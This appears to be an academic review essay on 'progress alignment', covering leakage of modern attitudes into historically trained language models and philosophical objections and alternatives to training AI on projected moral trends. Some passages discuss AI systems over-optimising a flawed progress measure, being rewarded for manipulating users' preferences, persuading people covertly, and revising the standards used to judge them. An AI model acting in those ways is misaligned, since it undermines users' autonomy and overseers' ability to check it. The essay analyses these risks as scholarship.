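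Modern attitudes could enter ProgressGym at three points. Qiu and colleagues started from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text. They had another modern model clean and rewrite the old texts, and they measured the results with questions from present-day surveys.

### What a modern base model keeps

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested whether a modern model can write like an author of 1905–1914. They first gave GPT-4o passages from books of those years, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. A program trained to date American prose then estimated when each continuation was written. Its estimates peaked in the twenty-first century, and showing GPT-4o 20 sample passages instead of one did not help. The program's estimates for GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to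 1914, peaked in the early twentieth century.

Fine-tuning, or further training on period examples, produced text that fooled the dating program, so the researchers turned to human experts. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. These included beriberi, which writers then often blamed on a fungus instead of a poor diet, and places outside Europe, which were often described with racial generalisations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 passages at a time and had it answer questions about the rest. For each question, experts saw four answers and tried to pick the one from a real book.

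The experts picked the real passage 56% of the time (83 times), the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time (45 times), and the answers of two models without fine-tuning 14% of the time combined. If the fine-tuned answers had been indistinguishable from real ones, the experts would have chosen the two about equally often.

Experts found it much harder to say whether a single answer was plausible for 1914. They often had to look up facts, and some decisions depended on questions such as "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Even specialists in the period could therefore miss a modern moral attitude in an answer.

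In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) used a method closer to ProgressGym's, also training Llama 3 further on old books. They divided books from 1750 to 1940 into five periods. For each period, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 and trained a much smaller model from scratch on the same 10 million tokens. The models then completed sentences that used words in senses the Oxford English Dictionary dates to a particular year.

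The researchers measured leakage as the share of later senses a model got right, divided by the share of earlier senses it got right. The division matters because a more capable model guesses both more accurately. A model that gets 20% of the later senses and 40% of the earlier ones right scores 0.5.

The fine-tuned models leaked more modern usage than the models trained from scratch. After training on books from 1750–1820, Llama 3 ranked "pound" as the most likely ending for a sentence that used the word in a sense connected with cars, while the model trained from scratch ranked it very unlikely. However, both models ranked "silver", meaning a silver medal, fairly high, probably because the sentence also mentioned gold.

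Modern moral views that leak into a model of the past are especially hard to identify, because a correct answer about the future can also be a good guess. If a model of 1780 condemns slavery, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model extended arguments in its texts or kept the modern verdict.

For most centuries, ProgressGym's models learned from far more than 10 million tokens of text, so they may have kept fewer of Llama 3's modern attitudes. Those attitudes probably leak most into the models of the 13th and 14th centuries, which had the least historical text to learn from.

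### How modern software rewrites and misreads old texts

One of ProgressGym's published text samples, a textbook from 1831, quotes *The Merchant of Venice*. Mistral-7B presumably changed Shakespeare's "Which touching but my gentle vessel's side" to "Which vessel touches me gently" when it put the text into modern English. This error is harmless, but rewriting can also remove moral judgements. If a sermon calls the child of an unmarried couple a bastard born in sin, and the model writes "a child born outside marriage", the preacher's condemnation disappears.

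Qiu and colleagues also instructed Mistral-7B to delete notes by modern editors, which should reduce leakage. But another published sample, a work about St Francis dated 1269, still contains a modern transcriber's note.

Newer models also misread old books. In *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) had GPT-5.5 label emotions and irony in 200 paragraphs of seventeenth-century English books from Early English Books Online, one of ProgressGym's sources. The model's labels for six emotions matched the researchers' own 94% of the time, but a model can score high on this measure by marking rare emotions as absent. On a stricter score, which gives equal weight to finding an emotion and noting its absence, GPT-5.5 got 0.69 out of 1 for emotions and 0.60 for irony.

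The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove their own labels are better. But when they studied two of the paragraphs closely, they found that the model had failed to account for the historical context and had misinterpreted the writers' positions. Such errors could badly distort a record of moral opinion. For example, a model that interpreted Jonathan Swift's satire *A Modest Proposal* literally would record it as support for eating children.

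Errors that grow with the age of a text can also create a false trend. When Johansen and colleagues had a model rewrite modern sentences in the styles of earlier periods, a program that identifies emotions was less accurate on the more archaic styles.

One recommended method is to have experts label a random sample of the texts and use their labels to correct the software's results. Suppose software finds that 30% of a century's sermons condemn some practice. In the random sample, it finds 32% but experts find 44%, so adding the missing 12 points to the overall figure gives 42%. Each century would need its own sample, because the errors change over time. This method can correct labels on surviving texts, but not a historical model's answers to new questions, because nobody has the true answers to compare them with.

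### Questions from the present

ProgressGym leaves out questions tied to a particular period, but some of the remaining ones still rely on modern assumptions. One is about how to interpret a new discovery about the origin of the universe, and one of its four answers is that the discovery adds to the "diverse stories and beliefs" humanity has constructed. Anyone who chooses this answer must be able to see their own religion as one story among many, which was probably rare in medieval Europe. The formal definition of the scores also counts the answer that the researchers call "progressively-inclined", so the measure includes a present-day idea of progress.

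The models' answers can also sound modern. When asked about God and the King, the 13th-century model included the sentence "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". This describes the belief from the outside, as a modern encyclopaedia might, whereas a 13th-century bishop would more likely have asserted it. The model could have learned this detached tone from Llama 3 or from the modern questions and answers used to train it to follow instructions.

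ProgressGym's models gave similar scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity across all nine centuries. The similarity could come from stable morality, leakage of modern attitudes from Llama 3, or questions too general to distinguish one century from another. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent, so an AI system could do well on their tests by tracking small variations on Llama 3's values.

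### Training only on old text

A model trained from scratch on old text has no earlier modern training to forget. The largest such model described here is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). *A Language Model from 1913* describes a smaller English model with an earlier cutoff. In October 2026, Kocur described Polish models with a 1918 cutoff. Liu (2026) described a Classical Chinese model whose training text was meant to stop at 1840 (*Lüshi-1840*). All four projects found material from after the cutoff in their texts or their models.

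| Model | Parameters | Training text | Later material found | How the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 | Details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany | Examining what the model knew |
| 1913 model | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, 1700–1913 | The founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 | Questions about later events |
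| Polish models | Up to 349 million | 3.1 billion words, 1800–1918 | 0.04–0.38% of the collection | Checking library records after training |
| Chinese model | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters, intended to predate 1840 | At least four later books, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor | Searching for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not used |

Wrong dates caused much of the leakage. Libraries often date a journal by the year it began, so volumes from long after 1913 passed the 1913 model's filter. An earlier version of that model could generate text about how the Civil Rights Act of 1964 abolished segregation. The researchers traced this to the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

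The library classified works in the Polish collection by literary period, which does not show when a translation was made. The training text therefore included 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. Even the lower estimate of later material, 0.04%, amounts to more than a million words.

Liu's first attempt made a worse mistake. It dated each Chinese book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, so it assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of 502–557. Most of that collection dated from before 1644, but twentieth-century material was scattered through it.

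Testing a finished model can miss leakage that a search of its training texts reveals. Liu measured the rebuilt model's surprise at historical records relative to a modern model's. This relative surprise was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, while general-purpose modern models showed almost no difference. This is good evidence that the rebuilt model was trained on much less text about the later period. But none of Liu's tests of the model revealed the later material found by the search.

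The event test in *A Language Model from 1913* has a similar limit. By the test's looser standard, the version of the model with the most instruction training showed knowledge of 0.6% of later events. But it showed knowledge of only 20.3% of earlier ones, so its training data may have covered many later events that it couldn't recall.

Modern influence can also return when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. To teach Talkie, Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers, and trained Talkie on conversations with another Claude model. After this process, an earlier version answered in lists, like a modern web article. They acknowledge that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour less true to its period. On a moral question, a modern AI judge might reward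 a balanced, tactful answer over the blunt condemnation common in the training text.

The developers of the 1913 model were stricter, allowing its example answers to use only words from an old source passage or a short list of common words such as "the". This keeps out modern vocabulary, though modern models still helped write some of the questions and select the examples.

Models with less leakage from modern texts may also give more offensive answers. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce the prejudices of their period, including antisemitism. Training the models not to express these attitudes would make them safer for the public but less useful for studying how the attitudes changed. It could also hide leakage, because researchers could no longer tell which tolerant answers came from the old texts.

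*A Language Model from 1913* warns that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into the model without its tests detecting them. A leaked fact can be identified by its date, but moral views are harder to date because people have held most of them in more than one period.

### Could these models test theories of moral change?

The AI researcher Owain Evans calls models trained only on past text "vintage" models. In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, he suggests using them to test forecasts and to measure how surprising new ideas were. For example, researchers might give a model with a 1600 cutoff hints towards Newton's laws. The same methods would suit several questions about moral change, though the talk does not propose a test of it.

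Researchers could use a model trained on text up to 1780 to study whether abolition was bound to happen. They could measure how well it predicts the abolitionist pamphlets of the following decade. Accurate predictions would suggest that the arguments were already developing. Researchers would need to compare the results with those for other new writing on similar subjects, because unfamiliar names and styles also make text harder to predict.

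Vintage models could also help test Strimling and colleagues' theory of which moral positions gain support, since today's ratings of the arguments may partly reflect which side won. A model trained on text up to 1930 could rate the arguments without information about the outcome, and researchers could then see whether its ratings predict the changes in later polls. Leakage would be a serious problem here. The early version of the 1913 model that contained information about the Civil Rights Act could have used it to "predict" the end of segregation.

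As a third approach, Underwood and colleagues suggest training models with and without a particular group of writers. For example, researchers could leave out the New Woman novels, which may have changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century, and see whether this changes the attitudes to marriage in a model's output. The comparison would show how much the novels changed the written record the model was trained on, but not how many readers they persuaded.

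Nobody seems to have tried any of these tests. Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 historical events, but did not analyze changes in moral opinion separately. *Time Machine Experiments* asks Talkie moral questions, mainly to study how the answers affect people today.

A simpler first step would be to repeat ProgressGym's moral questions with Talkie and its "modern twin", which Levine and colleagues built to the same design but trained on web text. If the two models gave similar answers about care, fairness and authority, the stability that Qiu and colleagues reported would be more credible, because Talkie did not start from a modern base. The researchers would have to use the version of Talkie from before its conversational training, or Claude's influence could make the two models look alike.

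Even a model trained on no text from after its cutoff would still reflect later attitudes to some degree. Survivorship bias leaves what Evans calls a "shadow of the future" on old records. Later generations had good reason to keep early attacks on slavery, since the opponents of slavery won. A model trained on what survives from before 1780 might therefore assign abolition a higher probability than a well-read person of the time would have.

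## Objections to training AI on a projected moral trend, and the alternatives

With perfect historical models, a developer would still need a reason to train an AI system on where moral opinion seems to be heading. Few published works criticise progress alignment directly. *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* (Kenward and Sinclair, 2021) comes closest, though it appeared three years before ProgressGym. Qiu and colleagues raise several of the problems themselves in the ProgressGym paper. Most other criticism comes from general arguments about AI and values that also apply to progress alignment.

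### Later values and better values

Qiu and colleagues call their approach to moral progress "strictly value-neutral" because they assume nothing in advance about its direction. Yet two of their three tests treat closeness to later centuries as a "measure of progress". Nobody needs an opinion on slavery to calculate that score, but it isn't neutral about time, because whatever people came to believe later counts as better.

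Which AI scores better can then depend on when the record ends. Suppose a society has decent values in one century, cruel values in the next and decent values again in the third. The values of a decent AI have similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 to those of the three centuries, while the values of a cruel AI have similarities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3. ProgressGym's prediction test replaces each similarity with the highest one from that century onwards and adds the results, so the decent AI scores 2.7 and the cruel one 2.1. If the record stopped after the second century, the decent AI would score 1.2 and the cruel one 1.8, so researchers living in the cruel century would pick the cruel AI.

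Philosophers have proposed standards of moral progress that don't depend on dates. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, whose book *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) Qiu and colleagues cite, concentrate on inclusion, which extends moral concern to those previously left out. They consider it an important kind of progress, but not the only one. Philip Kitcher, in *Moral Progress* (2021), compares morality to a technology that people improve by solving problems, with no final goal. He wants people to identify those problems through well-informed discussion that includes everyone affected. A third standard, reflective endorsement, counts a change as progress if the people it affects would accept it after learning the facts and hearing one another's reasons.

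Kenward and Sinclair use a more modest test, the Minimal Principle. Under this principle, a change in values counts as progress if it makes people behave in ways that greatly reduce the risk of catastrophic suffering, without a matching increase in human rights violations. A change that fails the test may still be progress.

The end of foot-binding in China is useful for comparing these standards. PROGRESS, a European research project on moral progress, lists it alongside the abolition of slavery and votes for women. The table compares it with a case of regress, the exclusion of Black voters in the American South after 1870.

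| Standard | End of foot-binding | Exclusion of Black voters |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to later values | Progress, because the practice has not returned | Progress if the record ends in 1910, regress if it ends in 1970 |
| Wider inclusion | Hard to classify | Regress |
| Solving moral problems | Progress, because it ended a cause of pain and disability | Regress, provided Black citizens help define the problem |
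| Endorsement on reflection | Progress, once families could stop together | Regress, provided Black citizens' answers count |
| Minimal Principle | Progress, if the suffering was large enough to be catastrophic | Not progress by this test, which cannot identify regress |

The end of foot-binding is hard to classify as an expansion of moral concern, because many parents who bound their daughters' feet already cared about them and did it to improve their chances of marriage. Reformers protected those chances by forming societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

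White politicians in the South claimed that excluding Black voters would end electoral fraud, so they too could say they were solving a problem. The claim fails under Kitcher's standard and reflective endorsement only because both require the consent of the people who lost the vote. An AI system trained on the published opinion of the time would have learned mostly one side's views.

One reply is that later values only need to be better on average. Qiu's funding appeal says that human values have made "huge, continual progress" over the past millennium. The abolition of slavery and the end of foot-binding support this claim. But other changes have only shifted the balance between things people value, such as loyalty to distant relatives and freedom to live as one likes. If people today see their second cousins less often than their ancestors did, that is no reason to think their descendants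 should see theirs even less. A developer could project only the trends that clearly benefited badly treated people, but someone would have to choose those trends, so the method would no longer be value-neutral.

Moral views can also change with circumstances. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) points to societies facing chronic scarcity that abandoned or killed some of their members, which most people in rich countries now find abhorrent. It argues that these practices were adaptive in those conditions. Even a reader who rejects that as a moral defence can accept that forecasting moral opinion requires forecasting how people will live.

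*Bounded Morality* (2026) defines progress as better performance on a fixed moral objective with the same resources, without reference to dates. Researchers could therefore conclude that a later society had done worse. The definition doesn't specify which objective to fix, and the paper takes no position on that.

### Ideas that no trend contains

In 1975, activists in Ithaca, New York, began using the term "sexual harassment" for something many women had experienced at work but had no common name for. A researcher in 1970 could have projected opinion on manners, wages or women's employment, but had no past answers about harassment to project because nobody had asked about it in those terms.

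Qiu and colleagues accept this objection. To address it, they suggest having AI systems work on moral philosophy, either as a separate route to progress alignment or alongside historical data.

The objection limits what a projection can find, but a projection could still be useful because many reforms applied an old idea to people it had left out. Campaigners for women's votes, for example, could use arguments about equal citizenship that men had already used for themselves, and a good historical model might learn that such arguments tend to spread. The model would help less with a new kind of question, such as what people owe to an AI system that might have experiences.

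### Learning from a single history

Researchers can't rerun human history to see which moral changes would happen again. If Brown is right that British abolitionism owed much to the American Revolution, a model trained on the historical record could treat the effects of one war as a general law of moral development.

The obvious reply is that many countries and many moral questions provide many examples. But countries copy and coerce one another, as Britain did when it used its power to spread abolition. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n countries have moral histories with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information on the average trend as

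n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent countries. With 20 countries and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 1.9. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 20 to about 7. ProgressGym has a further handicap, since nearly all its text is in English. Qiu and colleagues want to include more cultures, but note that combining texts which are neither independent nor alike raises statistical difficulties of its own.

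They also suggest training on realistic synthetic histories, in which simulated societies develop in different ways. An AI system could practise on thousands of these, but someone has to program how the simulated people change their minds. If the program makes fairness arguments persuasive, the AI will learn that they are persuasive, and a thousand simulated histories will provide no more evidence for this than one. Synthetic histories would be more useful for finding methods that fail under many different assumptions.

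### Optimising a flawed measure

Qiu and colleagues warn that an AI system trained to maximise a single, flawed measure of progress could over-optimise it. A measure becomes less reliable when people or machines select for high scores on it, a general problem often called Goodhart's law.

Suppose a developer compares 1,000 possible sets of values for an AI. Their true merit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the measure of progress adds random errors with the same standard deviation. On average, the highest-scoring set will appear to be 4.6 units above the mean, but its true merit will be only half that, 2.3 units above the mean. This is still much better than choosing at random, but the set with the highest true merit would be about 3.2 units above the mean.

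The researchers' remedy is to use several robust measures. Averaging four measures would raise the winner's expected merit to 2.9 units if their errors were independent, but would leave it at 2.3 if they all shared the same error. Shared errors are likely because measures built from the same archive would all omit people who left no writing.

Text also records what people profess more readily than what they do. Kenward and Sinclair give the example of Europeans who say they care as much about the environment as about other people, but act as though they don't. They argue that professed values tend to be more progressive than the values that drive behaviour, because stating a value takes less effort than acting on it. An AI trained to continue the trend in writing might produce ever stronger statements of concern. This could even do harm, since people who feel they have made a moral effort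 sometimes allow themselves to behave worse afterwards.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that to measure how close an AI system is to the right values, researchers must first write those values down in a form they can score. The paper adds that once a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, is established, it also influences what researchers count as progress. ProgressGym's questionnaire could have this effect if other teams competed for high scores on it.

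*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that frequent updates don't remove the difficulty, because new preference data or revised principles change the content of the target but still leave the AI with a target to optimise against. The paper favours a system whose moral concepts can themselves change through its dealings with people. Such a system would need its own safeguards, because it could revise the terms people use to judge it, which would make it harder to check.

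A developer could limit the damage by using a measure of progress to reject bad systems but never to train new ones. Checking fewer candidates also helps, because the more candidates a developer checks, the more likely it is to choose one whose high score comes from a large error in the measure.

### An AI ahead of its public

Kenward and Sinclair conclude that designers of AI systems that make moral decisions face a dilemma. If the systems encode present consensus, they may entrench it, much as English employment law kept rules for masters and servants long after those rules had stopped suiting modern workplaces. If they encode more progressive values, they lack authority and risk a backlash.

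On authority, they point out that many different sets of values would satisfy their Minimal Principle, so engineers would have to choose one according to their own outlook. Designers who try to reflect existing norms can at least claim some democratic legitimacy. Progress alignment uses a formula to select the values, but whoever chooses the formula still has a large influence on them, because ProgressGym's linear and quadratic formulas can give opposite results from the same three centuries of answers.

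The backlash argument draws on research into moral criticism, which finds that people often belittle someone whose conduct makes theirs look bad, particularly if that person seems to claim the moral high ground or doesn't have to follow the same advice. Both conditions could apply to a chatbot. Kenward and Sinclair knew of no direct tests on machines, but expected AI systems to be poor persuaders because a machine can offer reasons but can't set an example or make a sacrifice.

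Later evidence on persuasion points the other way, since the AI models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026 changed people's opinions more than elite debaters did. People may still come to distrust an AI that tries to persuade them. The voters whom Velez and colleagues exposed to hidden arguments became slightly less willing to use the chatbot. But developers can't rely on public resistance to stop an AI from persuading people of moral views they shouldn't hold, which makes the problem of authority more serious.

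Qiu and colleagues answer that extrapolation "removes the locking effect" of a model on human values, because the model is aimed at what people would have come to value without it. A limited version of this argument works. In the earlier calculation of lag, a chatbot that projects opinion forward by exactly the age of its data, such as a year and a half, describes present opinion and so neither slows nor speeds up moral change. ProgressGym's methods project one or two centuries beyond the latest answers, which would do far more than cancel a lag.

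Such an AI could change people's moral views quickly without causing moral drift, if it gave them good reasons that they accepted on reflection. The training method makes this less likely, because extra copies of a preferred answer teach a model which answer to give but not why it might be right. Qiu's list of ways his project could fail includes AI companies ignoring it and researchers choosing the wrong technical path, but omits the case where companies adopt the method and it moves people in a bad direction.

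Training AI to match the public's current values is not neutral either. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations, considers societies where people trust few outsiders and regard favouring relatives as a duty. A chatbot that followed local preferences there would turn the common sense of a corrupt system into advice and templates that anyone could use. The paper proposes holding AI to minimum standards that work against such habits. These standards would leave most moral questions to people, so setting them requires less authority than projecting future values in full, but someone must still decide what they are.

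Kenward and Sinclair suggest building systems that support human decisions without calculating moral values. A city council might ask such a system how each of three housing plans would affect rents, commuting and emissions, then weigh the results itself. The choice of which effects to report would still reflect somebody's values, but councillors could see which were included and ask for more.

### What people would want if they knew more

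Progress alignment tries to predict what people will value later. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) instead proposes working out what they would want under better conditions. In its example, a person asks for one of two boxes because he thinks it contains a diamond. An AI that knows the diamond is in the other box can infer that he would want that box if he knew this.

LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes the full proposal, in which an AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people they wish to be. It would do this for humanity as a whole and look for where people's wishes converge. The prediction could go against a historical trend. If a society were growing crueller because it believed a falsehood about a minority, its members might want something quite different once they knew the truth.

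Nobody knows how to make such a prediction or check it, because the idealised people don't exist. In the diamond example, the person can open the box and confirm that the AI was right, but no similar test exists for a claim about what a devout Catholic and a committed atheist would both want after centuries of shared experience. The order in which they heard the arguments might also affect what they ended up wanting.

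Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough. They compare the progress of society to sewing a patchwork quilt, and recommend treating alignment as managing conflict among people who will go on disagreeing. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) likewise holds that people have the detailed morality of their own culture and share no hidden goal for AI to discover.

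A defender of Yudkowsky's proposal can reply that the AI would act only on wishes that converge. If people still disagreed about euthanasia, the AI would not act on that question. This limit makes the proposal safer but less useful, since the moral questions people most want guidance on are often the ones they disagree about.

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad raise another problem for any kind of extrapolation. Evolution shaped human moral attitudes partly by favouring those that helped people survive and reproduce, which gives little assurance that the attitudes are correct. Better information might correct a belief about a diamond but leave an evolved bias towards one's own group unchanged. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach. In one version, delegates for rival moral views bargain over what an AI should do. The designers would have to decide which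 views get delegates and how many each gets.

### Waiting for a long reflection

If nobody knows which values to give AI, people could try to postpone the decision. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of its own destruction and then spend a long period working out what kind of future would be best. People would avoid irreversible steps until this "long reflection" was well advanced. Ordinary life would continue, and the philosophical debate might last for centuries.

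Delaying irreversible changes while people debate moral questions would keep those questions open, and it wouldn't require an AI to predict where the debate will end. But anyone who expected to lose the argument, or to gain by acting first, would have a reason not to wait. Robin Hanson objects that stopping people from making irreversible changes on their own would take something close to a world government. After centuries of suppressing unauthorised change, that government might be unwilling to give up its power, or might have produced a population that no longer wanted it to.

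Values could also drift during the wait, because people would be talking to AI systems that influenced which arguments they heard. MacAskill's less demanding goal is a morally exploratory world, in which many societies try different ways of living. This requires no agreed start or finish, but it would help only if people could leave failed experiments and learn from successful ones.

### Reasoning with AI

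Qiu suggests two ways for AI to help with moral reasoning. An AI system could itself work on moral philosophy, or it could question people as Socrates did to help them examine their own views. Either approach might supply new concepts that a projected trend can't. Questioning people also leaves the decision with them.

The main danger is that people will follow the AI without reasoning. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. Participants who read one of these answers tended to adopt the position it took, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it influenced them.

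A chatbot can steer people with questions as well as with answers. In the Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot raised only considerations that favoured one side. A better design would have the chatbot make the best case for each side. Researchers could then test whether participants could explain the view they rejected, and whether they kept their conclusions after talking to someone who disagreed.

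AI systems may also reason badly about morals on their own. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. Greater ability would not be enough to solve this problem, because a computer cannot check a moral argument the way it can check a proof. A clever argument for a terrible conclusion may contain a mistake that nobody has found yet.

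Qiu defends all these methods on the practical ground that they needn't be perfect and only have to work better than value lock-in. That standard is reasonable if lock-in is what would otherwise happen, but people who expect AI to cause rapid drift would compare the methods with that drift instead.

### When an AI changes what people want

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider the problem for a single user. Most alignment methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. If an AI can change those preferences, training it to satisfy people may also reward it for making people easier to satisfy. Qiu calls the work a first step towards a form of alignment that accounts for moral progress.

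Suppose an assistant could persuade a woman to care less about her family and more about her career. By her original values, evenings at home score 6 and evenings at work score 2. By the values she would acquire, they score 3 and 9. Whether the assistant should persuade her depends on which set of values should be used to judge the change.

| Values used to judge the outcome | Should the assistant persuade her? | Weakness |
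|---|---|---|
| Those she holds at the time | Yes, because 9 is more than 6 | Rewards the AI for creating preferences that are easy to satisfy |
| Her original ones | No, because 2 is less than 6 | Would also stop her from outgrowing a prejudice |
| Those she would have had without the AI | It depends on how she would have changed | Nobody can observe that life |
| Both old and new, with a veto for each | No, because her original values object | Blocks many changes she would later welcome |

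Progress alignment relies on the values whole societies would have had without the AI. Once nearly everyone uses chatbots, no unaffected population remains from which to estimate those values. They also wouldn't always deserve priority, since a cult or an advertiser may still sway a person the AI hasn't influenced.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that every one either permits influence people wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious. Training an AI to consider only the near future can reduce but not eliminate its incentive to change people, because some influence works quickly. Their analysis shows why a formula can't replace a judgement about which changes are good, but it doesn't provide that judgement.

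### Room for growth in Claude's constitution

AI companies can't wait for philosophers to agree about ethics. Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude using a written constitution, and announced a new version in January 2026. The constitution's central ethical aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" who can handle moral uncertainty and disagreement. Under the constitution, Claude should treat moral questions as open and not commit to a single theory.

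It also makes room for moral growth, without setting a target date or relying on a projected trend. It describes human ethical traditions as still developing and expresses the hope that Claude's ethics can develop in ways those traditions would endorse. If Claude comes to understand a moral question better than people do, it should use legitimate dialogue and argument to help them see this.

The constitution is much more cautious about actions. Claude may reach unusual conclusions in a discussion, but should have a strong default of behaving conventionally. It should treat a serious conflict with values that most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. In a slaveholding society, an AI with these instructions could argue against slavery if someone raised the subject, and might decline to help sell a slave. But if nearly everyone accepted slavery, it would also have reason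 to doubt its argument. The rule protects people from an AI with confident but mistaken views, but risks slowing the AI down when it is right and most people are wrong.

Lawfare criticises the constitution for taking its values from one culture, the educated and democratic West, which emphasises privacy and personal autonomy. By default, the constitution prescribes professional reticence on contested political and social questions, so many users would not hear Claude's own view unless the developer changed the default. This reduces the risk that Claude will lead opinion, but the company still decides which questions count as contested. A question may also stop seeming contested because people keep hearing the same answer from chatbots.

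*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) acknowledges that the long-term social effects of writing a constitution for an AI are still unknown. In its simulations, values that became fixed in the most connected members of a network spread disproportionately to everyone else. A chatbot with many millions of users is connected to more people than any preacher or newspaper editor has been, and its developer can revise its constitution without asking its users.
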